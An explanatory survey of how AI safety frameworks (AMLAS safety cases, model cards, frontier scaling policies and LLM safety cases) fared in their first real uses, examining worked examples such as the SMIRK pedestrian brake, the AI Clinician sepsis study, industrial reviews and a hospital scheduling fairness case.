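# What the First Real Uses of AI Safety Frameworks Showed That Their Proposals Did Not

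## What the frameworks promised and what counts as a first use

An AI safety framework is a published method or policy that sets out how people should assess, document or decide on the safety of an AI system. Some contain dozens of pages of engineering guidance, and one is a two-page form. Most were published before anyone had tried them on a real product, so their writers had to guess what engineers and managers would be able to do when following them. People have now used frameworks from four families, so outsiders can check some of those guesses.

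### Four proposals and their assumptions

The safety case, the oldest idea in the group, comes from outside AI. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Britain formally introduced it for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Companies in energy and transport traditionally followed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that following rules didn't push companies to assess the safety of the whole system, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains. With a safety case, reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

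In February 2021, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York extended this discipline to neural networks and other components that learn from data. Their *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* sets out a six-stage process that runs alongside development, from scoping to deployment. At the end of each stage, the engineers fill in a template argument with their own evidence, and the completed arguments together form the component's safety case. In one example, a self-driving car is approaching a crossing. Its designers require the vision component to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct position, from 50 metres away. For the neural network, this becomes a limit on the size of the boxes it draws around people. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest one that would hold the whole pedestrian.

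The method works only if somebody can translate "notice the pedestrian" into a number without losing what keeps the pedestrian safe. It also needs a figure for acceptable risk from elsewhere, because Hawkins and colleagues take the safety requirements for the whole car as an input and explicitly assume in the argument that those requirements are correct. They acknowledged that the work was at an early stage, and their document closes with a plan to validate the process on case studies and a request that readers apply it and share their experience.

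Model cards are much less demanding. A model card is a short standard document stating what a model is for, how its makers tested it and where it fails. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers attach one to every trained model they release. They worried that people were discovering faults only after the damage had begun, as when Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. The proposed card has nine sections, including intended use, test data and ethical considerations. Its main content is test results broken down by group and by combinations of groups, because a good average can hide a terrible result for, say, older women. Buyers would use the cards to compare models, and people affected by a model's decisions could cite them when seeking a remedy.

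All of that assumes that developers will fill in the form fully and honestly without being required to. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's usefulness "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They also wrote in the template that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and they allowed a company with proprietary data to give a basic summary instead.

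A frontier safety framework is a company policy that ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities in the most advanced general-purpose AI models. It is supposed to stop people from doing what they want to do. Around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explained the need for such policies with a comparison to cars. If each new model of car had some chance of developing a dangerous new power, such as a rocket boost, you would want to check every new car for such powers and have a plan for what to do if you found one.

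Anthropic (2023) had published the first such plan that September, under the name Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In the same month, the testing organisation METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea, later gave it its standard wording in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary to ensure this. Capability X is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach a malicious amateur to a substantial chance of building and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may deploy such a model only if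 a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer who can't meet both conditions should not deploy or keep the model.

If-then commitments appealed partly because people who disagreed about AI could sign the same rule. Someone who expects dangerous models next year expects safeguards to take effect then, while someone who never expects such models has agreed to little more than some testing. Sixteen companies promised in 2024 to write frameworks along these lines, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), count eleven that have followed Anthropic in adopting one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes if-then commitments as a key part of these documents. The frameworks differ, though, in what they require once a condition is met. Under the framework of the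 Emirati company G42, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a missing deployment safeguard means restricting the model's release, while a missing security safeguard means pausing its further development. Google DeepMind's first framework left safeguards to be chosen case by case.

The frameworks' main assumption is that a company can tell where a model stands relative to a threshold. Anthropic's first policy depended heavily on this. The company undertook to test its models every time "effective compute" (roughly, training effort adjusted for better techniques) grew fourfold, and also every three months, to catch improvements made after training. It aimed to have the tests trigger early, leaving a sixfold margin in effective compute before a model became dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, for example, the tests would trigger at 100.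 A model at 99 units would pass, but the next test, at 396 units, would trigger before the model reached 600. The arithmetic is sound, but using it requires knowing that the danger begins at 600 units and not at 300, and Anthropic conceded in the same policy that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do.

Some people noticed early that the frameworks depended on accurate evaluations and clear thresholds. METR argued that developers bound by such policies would halt when they saw dangerous capabilities and continue when they didn't, but added in brackets "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collected complaints that the thresholds were too loosely worded to trigger anything reliably. OpenAI's framework, for instance, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and reasonable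 people could disagree about whether the same test results showed meaningful help.

A second assumption is that developers will be willing to pause. Pausing is very expensive, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) relays a warning from the governance researcher Jonas Schuett that this gives developers a strong incentive to comply only superficially. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July 2026, is the ninth version of the policy, so any claim that the company did or didn't follow its policy has to specify the version.

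The fourth family is the safety case again, this time for language models. A frontier safety framework covers everything a company builds, whereas Buhl and colleagues wanted a separate argument for each system. The developer would write it before a major decision such as a release, an independent reviewer would scrutinize it, and a board or regulator would then decide. A developer could show that a model falls below every threshold in the company's framework and still not have a safety case, because the developer must also explain why models below those thresholds are safe enough. In their sketch, the developer sets out to show that the yearly chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. The developer argues from inability, using tests that show the system stays short of certain red lines to conclude that it couldn't cause serious harm even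 if it tried. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that such a case would be sound, even for models of the near future.

For this to work, tests of what a model can't do have to support a conclusion as strong as one in ten million, which is a lot to ask of them. A method from nuclear plants and aircraft also has to work for chatbots. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think that much of the method was lost in the transfer. Engineers in their field maintain a safety case from the start of design until the system is scrapped, while the AI versions mostly begin once the model exists and rest on testers having found nothing alarming. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it got through tests without crashing. The objection is fair, although the traditional method has less evidence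 behind it than its reputation suggests. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective but that there is little empirical evidence either way.

### Illustrations, worked examples and live uses

Authors often say that they have "applied" a framework, and the word covers at least three activities that deserve very different amounts of trust.

An illustration appears inside the proposal and is made by the people who want the framework adopted. The one-in-ten-million sketch is an illustration, for a system that doesn't exist. So are the two cards that Mitchell and colleagues included, for a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments, although they call them worked examples. The toxicity card records that the first version of the classifier performed badly on several identity terms, including "lesbian" and "gay", but users had already reported this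 fault. The card shows that the form has room for such a finding, but not whether a team filling it in before release would have looked for it.

In a worked example, someone applies the whole method to a concrete system to show that it can be done, but no deployment depends on the result. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), for example, presents a safety case for the pedestrian detector in an automatic emergency brake. It follows AMLAS, a process that yields 34 separate pieces of safety evidence. It is much harder to gloss over difficulties in a worked example than in an illustration, because someone eventually has to produce each piece of evidence. However, the work is not done under commercial pressure.

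A live use is an application of a framework on which a release, a delay or a safeguard depended. For example, in May 2025 Anthropic switched on its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards under its own scaling policy, for models that customers were going to use (Anthropic, 2026). Live uses are the best test of a framework because people have reasons to want a particular answer. They are also usually the hardest for outsiders to examine, since the company holds most of the evidence.

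A first use is the first documented application of a framework to a real system, document or decision, as opposed to its proposal. Worked examples and live uses can both qualify, but illustrations can't, even when they involve a real product. For example, Anthropic's first RSP classified Claude 2, the company's model at the time, at the second of its safety levels. Anthropic stated in the same document that the new commitments did not alter current uses of Claude, so no decision depended on the classification.

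### Gaps, workarounds and reinterpretations

When people first use a framework, things go wrong in different ways that are easy to confuse. A fire drill helps to distinguish them. An office might require everyone to leave the building within four minutes of hearing the alarm and gather in the car park, where the fire warden checks that nobody is missing.

At the first evacuation drill, the warden counts 61 people in the car park but can't tell whether that is everyone, because the rule doesn't provide for a list of who was in the building. The missing list is a gap, meaning something a framework needed in practice but did not supply.

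Suppose builders have fenced off the car park, so the warden sends everyone to the bus stop across the road and counts them there. This is a workaround, a substitute that people adopt because they can't meet a requirement as written. It may be as good as the original or better (the bus stop is further from the fire), but somebody should write it down and ask whether it serves the same purpose.

Finally, suppose that the last people reach the street after six minutes, and the office manager decides that "leave the building" means getting through the fire doors into the stairwell, which everybody did in under four. This is a reinterpretation, a change in what people take a requirement to mean, with or without a change in its text. The manager might be right, if the stairwell is fireproof. But the manager will record a pass in the logbook, and later readers won't learn about the six minutes.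 A gap is usually easy to notice because somebody gets stuck, and a workaround is visible because people are standing at the wrong bus stop. An outsider can detect a reinterpretation only by knowing both what the rule meant before and what people actually did.

One case can turn into another. A warden with no list might work around the gap by asking each team to vouch for its own members. If the next edition of the rule then defines "nobody is missing" as "no team has complained", the workaround has become a reinterpretation.

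How much outsiders can see of a first use depends on who recorded it. Academic worked examples come first and show the most, because they usually include the argument along with the evidence. Industrial trials and expert reviews provide less published detail, but they involve companies with commercial products, including driverless trucks. The evidence on model cards comes mainly from surveys in which researchers tally what developers filled in and what they left blank. Anthropic has reported on its own adherence to its scaling policy, including lapses. After those self-reports come the live decisions, in which companies had to judge whether a new model had reached a danger threshold. The first safety cases for language models brought in outside reviewers, who could disagree in public. California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on the frontier frameworks in writing rules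 for AI companies. The newest evidence comes from compliance checks, in which watchdogs and researchers have begun to compare what the companies published with what they did.

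## Worked examples of assurance for machine-learned components

Several teams have tried AMLAS at its designers' invitation. They have applied it to an emergency brake for a simulated car, a wildfire detector for small satellites, a program that recommends drug doses in intensive care, and a delivery vehicle that learns how to reach a goal. The teams soon ran into questions that the guidance doesn't answer.

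### How AMLAS builds an argument

Hawkins and colleagues specify what developers have to produce at each of six stages when building, for example, a camera system that has to spot pedestrians.

1. Scoping. Safety engineers start from the hazards of the whole car and work out which of them the camera system has to control. They write down what it must do and in which surroundings, without mentioning neural networks. If a radar or a human driver would catch some of its mistakes, they can ask less of it.
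2. Safety requirements. The team translates that duty into numbers that somebody can test. Some must concern performance (how often the model is right) and some robustness (whether it stays right when the light or the pedestrian's pose changes). To check the numbers, experts review them, or the team simulates a system that obeys them and watches what happens.
3. Data. The team specifies what the data must look like in terms of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. It then gathers separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification, and justifies any shortfall. There will be shortfalls. A road-sign reader that has to cope with 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction faces 16,856 combinations.
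4. Learning. Developers train candidate models, try them on the internal test data and choose one. They keep a log of their decisions and the reasons.
5. Verification. People who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the chosen model on data the developers have never seen, and they are supposed to try to break it. Every safety requirement needs at least one such test or a mathematical proof.
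6. Deployment. Engineers install the model, list the errors they expect from it, show that the rest of the system can tolerate them, and run the whole thing through realistic scenarios. Once the system is in service, they monitor whether assumptions such as "daylight only" still hold.

A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

The template arguments from the six stages combine into a tree of claims, drawn in a standard notation. The top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in the surroundings the engineers described. Two claims support it, one about developing the model and one about deploying it. The development claim holds only if the numbers from stage 2 are a fair translation of what the car needs and the model meets them. Each requirement gets its own claim, supported by test results or a proof. The arguments about data and training attach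 at the side of the tree, as reasons to trust the model and the tests.

This layout helps a critic find the weak spot. A model can pass every test by a wide margin, and the safety case still fails if the test thresholds were wrong. The usual evidence for those thresholds is a record of an expert review or a simulation, which is much weaker than a test score.

### SMIRK and the number 93

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency brake that exists only in a simulator. Markus Borg and colleagues, from Swedish research institutes and engineering firms, built it and published the entire safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They believe theirs is the first complete application of AMLAS by people who had not designed it. But AMLAS's designers gave them a workshop, and many of SMIRK's requirements come from an earlier study of pedestrian crossings that four of those designers had co-written.

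The team restricted SMIRK's operating conditions as much as it could. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian appears, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from impact, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network then checks whether the image resembles the training data. The car brakes if both checks are positive and the detection also passes a final check against simple rules, such as that a pedestrian can't be in midair.

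A workshop identified two hazards: SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for nothing, which the team called ghost braking. To control both, the engineers required the car to start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. For missed pedestrians, they then required the camera component to identify pedestrians whenever the radar indicates less than four seconds to impact. The team took the four-second figure from an earlier research system and checked it against SMIRK's braking distances. Up to this point, each step follows reasonably from the one before. The next step sets the test target, which requires the component to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.

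The SMIRK team took the 93% figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Hawkins and colleagues had included it to show what a performance requirement might look like, and they state that their examples serve only to clarify. Another example in the same document gives a self-driving car's pedestrian detector a target of 80%. AMLAS leaves the acceptable level of risk to whoever assesses the whole vehicle, but SMIRK's hazard workshop had rated the danger in words ("very high") rather than as a rate of accidents. The team could not derive a number from the earlier steps, so it used the illustrative one as a safety requirement.

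Borg's team gave some support for the 93% figure. Reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected the requirements and added two about pedestrians' size and appearance. The team also reports validating the figure in a feasibility study and later in system tests. But the detector caught every pedestrian at the first opportunity in the system tests, so they provide little evidence about a car whose detector misses one image in fourteen.

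The 93% target also fits badly with another of SMIRK's requirements, that the component miss the pedestrian at most once in 99% of five-image sequences. A detector that missed 7% of images at random would meet the target, but about 4% of its sequences would contain two or more misses, four times the 1% allowed. This suggests that nobody derived the two requirements from a common idea of how safe the car should be.

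Four years later, AMLAS's six designers outlined a better way to derive a performance requirement, using stop signs as the example (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*). The derivation starts with how many signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful human driver. This limit and the number of signs the car will meet determine the permissible chance of missing any one sign. The camera's frame rate then helps to determine how many images the detector must get right. The example arrives at 95% of images within 80 metres, but the paper gives none of the intermediate values and lists the definition of precise metrics for safety requirements among the method's open questions.

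### What SMIRK's tests found

Engineers from a partner firm who had not helped to build the network ran the final tests, as AMLAS specifies. SMIRK detected the pedestrian in 96.1% of images within 80 metres, or 94.4% with the check for unfamiliar images switched on, both above the target.

The requirement was for accuracy, but the team measured correct detections as a share of all images in range, including more than 5,000 with no pedestrian to detect. This makes the network look worse than it was. It failed to draw any box in only 210 of the roughly 152,000 images that did contain a pedestrian.

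The engineers also had to decide what counts as a detection. SMIRK keeps the 10% limit on box size from the AMLAS crossing example as a rule for labelling the data. For the network's own boxes, the team looked at pictures, discussed them and settled on a minimum overlap of one half with the correct box, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box with twice the area of the correct one would just pass. That may be fine for an emergency brake, since the system only has to detect that somebody is there, but the team again set the number by judgement rather than taking it from the method.

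The check for unfamiliar images was the project's main invention. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds images like its training data well and others badly, so a large error signals an unfamiliar image. SMIRK needed the check because the pedestrian detector alone produced false detections in 0.21% of images, against a limit of 0.1%. With the autoencoder the rate fell to 0.015%, and SMIRK rejected all the cubes and pyramids that the testers sent across the road. The team switched the check off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it was unreliable.

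The autoencoder also increased the number of missed pedestrians. Within 50 metres, misses rose from 165 images to 2,927, or from 0.18% to 3.2%, which is still within the permitted 7%, another loose target. The final test data contained only three human figures: a woman in business dress, a child and a male construction worker. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 were of the construction worker. The training data had shown only people in casual and business clothes, so the autoencoder may well have treated work clothes as unfamiliar.

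All of those extra misses occurred within 50 metres. Every figure followed the same 616 scripted routes, so the worker should appear at that range in about as many images as the child, who appeared in 30,731. If so, SMIRK missed him in roughly 8% of them, more than the 7% allowed. Borg and colleagues checked children separately, as the most troublesome group, and found that SMIRK met its targets for them. Their log of erroneous behaviour covers distant children and partly hidden pedestrians, but not the construction worker. To their credit, they published complete tables, which allow anyone to find this out.

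As written, the sequence rule allows at most 1% of sequences to contain two or more misses. With the autoencoder on, 2.3% did, but the results section applies a limit of 3% and records a pass. The 3% could be an error left over from an earlier draft, but it has the same effect as reinterpreting the requirement, and a reader who looked only at the verdict would miss it.

None of this means that the simulated car was dangerous. In 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, four of them with the construction worker, it started braking every time and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and hit them at 15.99 metres per second. This counts as a pass because the test requires only that the car start braking.

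Some gaps had no good workaround. A pedestrian detector needs examples of things that aren't pedestrians. A camera on a real road records these automatically, but a simulator contains only what somebody puts in it. The team added cylinders to the training images and concluded that how to specify such examples for simulated data remains an open question. Concerns about liability also made the industrial partners so reluctant to attach their names to a safety claim that the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what, and it accepts that this weakens the study.

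SMIRK's tests leave much unknown about how it would perform on real roads. The safety case does not cover rain, darkness, dirt on the lens, other traffic, or people sitting or lying on the road. It also leaves out most of the variety among pedestrians, because the more than 200,000 images show only three human figures. The radar results are doubtful too, because the simulator gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every other object a simple spherical one.

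### Wildfires from orbit

The wildfire detector is closer to a product. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applied AMLAS to it with the space company Craft Prospect. Small satellites can't send all their pictures to the ground, so the idea is for an onboard model to detect fires and send down only what matters. Richard Hawkins and Chiara Picardi had helped design AMLAS, but their co-authors, Lucy Donnell and Murray Ireland, had not.

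The hazards are that the satellite might miss a fire, report one that isn't there or put it in the wrong place. Unlike SMIRK's hazards, these don't harm anyone immediately. Harm depends on what the emergency services do when they receive an alert, or when they don't. AMLAS covers only the machine-learned component, so a safety case for the detector can't establish that a fire crew will arrive in time. Paterson and colleagues accept this limit and tell users to combine AMLAS with guidance for the whole system.

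The project behind the detector also used AMLAS for a second, ground-based model that maps burnt areas, and wrote up both as practical guidance for other space engineers (University of York, *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*). This guidance is useful for learning how to carry out the AMLAS steps, but it is weaker evidence that they suit people without access to the method's designers.

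### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that makes organs fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but there is no consensus on the right doses. The AI Clinician recommends doses of both. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions lead to rewards. The reward was the patient's survival after 90 days. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the program learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in a Boston database. It makes a new recommendation for every four hours of a patient's stay.

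Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied the principles of AMLAS to the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. Two of the six authors, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli, had helped design AMLAS. The other four, at Imperial College London, had not, and the paper presents the AI Clinician as their group's earlier work.

The second stage of AMLAS was the hard part. Engineers can't easily turn "give a safe dose" into a test when experts disagree on what a safe dose is and no good simulator of sepsis exists. To work around this, the team defined four kinds of decision that looked plainly wrong and counted how often the doctors in the records had made them.

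| Patient's condition | Treatment that counts as hazardous | How often clinicians chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| High blood pressure | The maximum dose of vasopressor | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins, a rough sign of too little fluid | No fluid | 356 of 661 (53.8%) |
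| Normal blood pressure, but a lot of accumulated fluid and high pressure in the central veins | The maximum dose of fluid | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

Doctors made a "plainly wrong" decision more than half the time, which casts doubt on the definition. Festor and colleagues found that the patients with untreated low blood pressure were often less ill in other respects, and they suggest that the doctors may have chosen to tolerate it. They also concede that no clear threshold separates low blood pressure from normal, so they repeated the comparison with a range of thresholds. The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous recommendations than the doctors in three of the four scenarios, and in the remaining one (no fluid despite low pressure in the arteries and central veins) the difference was not statistically significant.

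Across all 984,269 decision points, the doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions, or 2.2%, and the AI Clinician would have made 20,079. The team then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. AMLAS offers no way to calculate such a penalty, so the team found by trial and error how large it had to be to change the recommendations. The retrained version made 18,929 hazardous recommendations, 12% fewer than the doctors.

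The team got the 12% figure by scoring the program on the same four kinds of decision they had taught it to avoid, using the training data. AMLAS's verification stage is meant to use data that the developers have never seen. The result shows that the penalty worked as intended, and that the program could learn to avoid particular mistakes without losing much of its estimated benefit to patients. It doesn't show that the program is 12% safer than a doctor. The original version is a fairer comparison with doctors because the team hadn't trained it on the four scenarios, and it made about 1,400 fewer hazardous choices than they did out of nearly a million.

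More fundamentally, no patient received any of these doses. A patient's blood pressure in the afternoon depends partly on what the doctors gave that morning. If the AI Clinician had chosen the morning dose, the patient might have been in a different condition by the afternoon, perhaps one that none of the four scenarios describes. Old records also can't show when a doctor would follow the advice or overrule it. Festor and colleagues call their approach necessary but not sufficient, and describe the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that nobody should use as it stands.

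### Reinforcement learning strains the method

AMLAS was designed mainly for supervised learning, where people collect and label examples before training starts. Its designers thought it might also help with reinforcement learning, particularly through its guidance on safety requirements and data, but the difficulty arose at the data stage.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method under the name AMLAS-RL. Its running example is a vehicle that navigates to a goal as part of a delivery system. A vehicle like this produces its own training data by driving, and where it drives depends on what earns rewards. But engineers are supposed to settle the properties of the data in stage 3, before they design the rewards in stage 4.

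Suppose developers argue in stage 3 that the data will cover plenty of driving near obstacles. In stage 4 they add a heavy penalty for going near obstacles, which sounds like a safety improvement. The vehicle then keeps its distance and gathers little data near them, so the stage 3 argument no longer holds. The AI Clinician did not have this problem because it learned from old hospital records and never tried out a dose.

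AMLAS-RL leaves the overlap between the two stages for future work, along with a trial on a physical robot. The engineers plan to train the robot in simulation, so they will also need evidence that what it learned there still holds in the real world.

### Hazards that appear in use

A team can test only for the hazards it has thought of. Paterson and colleagues describe an application of AMLAS to a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer, which is in clinical trials and already in clinical use. Deployment revealed hazards that nobody had identified during design. In one, the system correctly reports cancer but marks too little of the affected tissue on the map it gives the doctor, an error that a test scoring only the diagnosis would miss.

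After the discovery, the team returned to the hazard analysis that feeds stage 1. The designers also expanded the deployment stage in their 2025 account of AMLAS. Engineers now log every assumption about the hardware and surroundings, and check the actual equipment against the log before the system goes into service. Afterwards, they monitor whether the model still meets its requirements and whether those requirements are still the right ones.

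## Industrial trials, expert reviews and driverless trucks

Unlike SMIRK's developers, companies with customers have to fit a safety method around deadlines, regulators and other people's equipment. A few have described their experience, though in less detail than the academics. Two medical companies answered questions about AMLAS. Siemens engineers tried a method of their own on a toy car and then worked on a safety case for a driverless train. A firm that schedules doctors' training helped build an argument that its software is fair, and the trucking company Aurora relied on a safety case when it sent driverless trucks down a Texas highway.

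### Two medical companies examine AMLAS

Regulators wrote their rules for medical software with hand-coded programs in mind. While they were revising those rules, NHS Digital, which ran IT systems for England's health service, looked into whether AMLAS could fill the gap. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, consulted two manufacturers whose products were in use or ready to be used. One makes a program that checks mammograms as a second reader alongside a radiologist. The other makes a program that identifies the patients most likely to need emergency care, so that the company's staff can coach them in managing their health.

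The reviewers held three one-hour online workshops with each company, asking about all six stages of AMLAS. Neither company built a safety case, so the review records what experienced people expected to be able to do. This is weaker evidence than SMIRK that anyone can carry out the method, but better evidence of whether a busy company would. The reviewers weren't neutral. Ibrahim Habli, one of the six authors, had helped design AMLAS, three others worked for health technology companies, and the programme that developed AMLAS funded the work. These ties make their complaints more believable, but they also make it slightly harder to trust their overall verdict that AMLAS suits healthcare if somebody writes supplementary guidance.

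Both companies said they could follow the first stage, and Laher and colleagues found nothing in the companies' testing that conflicted with the verification stage. The companies already split their data, tested candidate models against targets and adjusted the models. But neither had derived its targets as AMLAS requires, by starting from the harm a patient might suffer and working down to a number. They started from standard performance measures and treated a good score as a sign of safety.

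The patient-risk company, for instance, wanted an "area under the curve" above 0.80. This means that if you randomly pick one patient who will need emergency care and one who won't, the model gives the first a higher risk score more than four times in five. The figure doesn't measure what happens to the patients the model ranks too low. The company also wanted the model never to miss a patient in connection with an extreme event such as death. This second target is based on harm, but the company can check it only against the deaths in its data. If there were 100 deaths and the model missed none, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%.

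The mammogram company argued that for a product like its own "it is difficult to separate improved performance with improved safety". The argument has some merit, since a missed cancer is the harm people worry about. But the model could still work badly for some groups of patients, and the company accepted that safety also depends on how a hospital uses the program. A radiologist who trusts the program too much as a second reader may look less carefully.

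Neither company set the safety requirements for data that AMLAS specifies, because both mostly used what their partner hospitals had. Screening records leave out people who don't attend screening. The patient-risk company called AMLAS's final test on unseen data "tricky" because extra data might be hard to get. The mammogram company runs its model at each new hospital and, if necessary, calibrates it with that hospital's data. After calibrating, it needs a second batch of data from the same hospital to test the model fairly.

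AMLAS requires a log of development decisions, which neither company kept as part of a safety process. The patient-risk company warned that engineers want to deploy models and could see safety as extra work that distracts from their main job. It suggested that they identify the steps that most affect performance and log only changes to those. This is a sensible compromise, but the log will miss changes to other steps that unexpectedly turn out to matter. The reviewers also wanted AMLAS to specify where clinicians must take part, though they acknowledged that clinicians' time is hard to get.

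The most important complaint was that AMLAS puts most of the responsibility for deployment on the developer, even though the mammogram program has to run in a hospital, on its computers and among its staff. English standards already give one set of safety duties to the manufacturer and another to the organisation that uses the product, a division AMLAS lacked. Laher and colleagues also asked for additional stages to cover monitoring and changes after deployment, three years before AMLAS's designers expanded that part of their guidance.

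### A toy car and a driverless train

*Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* (Zeller, 2023) presents an industrial case study, according to its subtitle. Marc Zeller works at Siemens, but the system in the study was a toy car, which *PANORover* (Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck, 2021) had introduced as a demonstrator. A person steers the car by remote control, and it overrides the driver by braking or slowing down when its distance sensors or camera detect an obstacle.

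Engineers have long analysed machines with fault trees, which start from a hazard such as a collision and work down through the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. However, a neural network can miss a pedestrian even when no part is broken. Zeller therefore added a second kind of cause, the deficiency, which combines a weakness in the system with the conditions that expose it. For example, a network that recognises people poorly in low sun causes trouble only when the sun is low. The completed tree shows which combinations of failures and deficiencies are enough to cause a collision or an unnecessary stop (the same two hazards as SMIRK's), and therefore where the system has no safeguard against a mistake. Different experts can also build separate branches and join them later, which is useful in a large company.

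The method can't yet be used to estimate how likely a collision is. For ordinary parts, the calculation is simple. If a crash requires two independent parts to fail on the same trip, and each fails on one trip in 1,000, the chance of a crash on a given trip is one in a million. To make the same calculation for the network, engineers would need to know how often the bad conditions arise and how often the network fails in them. Zeller had no method for estimating this and left it to future research. The SMIRK team had much the same problem when it borrowed its 93% figure.

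Siemens then took part in safe.trAIn, a three-year German project with 16 partners and a budget of €23 million, which aimed to show that an AI system could spot obstacles for a driverless regional train. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, worked through 22 known ways in which machine learning can undermine safety. They thought they had suitable methods for 17. They dismissed another, the risk that the objects to be detected might change over time, on the grounds that humans won't evolve during the life of a train.

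That left four problems that the project could not show to be under control: the difference between synthetic and real images, unreliable behaviour in rare situations, the model's uncertainty, and changes in the data once the train is in service. The project did not address the model's uncertainty at all. Methods exist for handling changes in the data, but nobody had tried them on this case. The difference between synthetic and real images also matters a great deal for SMIRK's simulator-based safety case. Zeller and Schnitzer criticised that safety case for another reason, writing that the argument is huge even with such restricted driving conditions, and that it still isn't clear whether it is complete.

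Unlike the worked examples, the train project also had an assessor whose usual business is approving other companies' products. TÜV NORD, a German inspection and certification company, judged the trial safety case and reported on it in *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*. The obstacle detector did not yet achieve the required range of 600 metres. The assessors considered the approach suitable in principle, but wanted the developers to carry it out more thoroughly in many places, above all in proving that their safety measures worked as claimed.

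They also noticed that nobody had examined the training tools. These tools produce a neural network from examples, so a fault in a tool can end up in the product, where it is harder to find than in ordinary software, whose functions a programmer writes by hand.

TÜV NORD concluded more broadly that assessing conventional software largely means checking it against rules, while assessing machine learning relies more on expert judgement of the particular case. This should concern manufacturers, because they can read a rule before spending any money but can't know in advance how an assessor will judge their product, and a second assessor might disagree with the first.

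### Arguing that a hospital schedule is fair

Doctors in training must spend fixed periods in several medical fields, often at more than one hospital. The company rotable sells software that plans these rotations. Marc Hauer, a computer scientist, and colleagues used it to test whether an assurance case would work for fairness. An assurance case has the same structure as a safety case but can cover qualities other than safety. They published their lessons in 2023, and Hauer's *Accountability of AI-based Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2024) gives a fuller account.

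The team first had to find out what "fair" meant, so it interviewed students, doctors and hospital administrators, who gave seven answers. Students wanted a say in where they went, a guaranteed minimum stay at each hospital, similar total training times for everyone and early notice of their next move. Interviewees also wanted protection from discrimination, an explanation of how the plans were made, and statistics to check them with. Protection from discrimination is the only one of the seven that computer scientists usually measure.

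Building the argument in a large group was slow, so two people wrote a first draft from these concerns. Small groups then met every three weeks to revise it, and members made their own changes between meetings. Hauer, who led the process, recommends a facilitator from outside the development team, because a developer might steer the discussion away from known problems.

The finished argument had about 70 sub-claims and required about 80 pieces of evidence, of which some 30 were distinct. Many documents supported several claims, so a mistake in one document could weaken every claim that relied on it. When the team checked which evidence it could supply, it found that about half was missing because the software still lacked the necessary functions, such as a way for students to comment on their plans. About a quarter concerned things that nobody had originally intended the system to provide.

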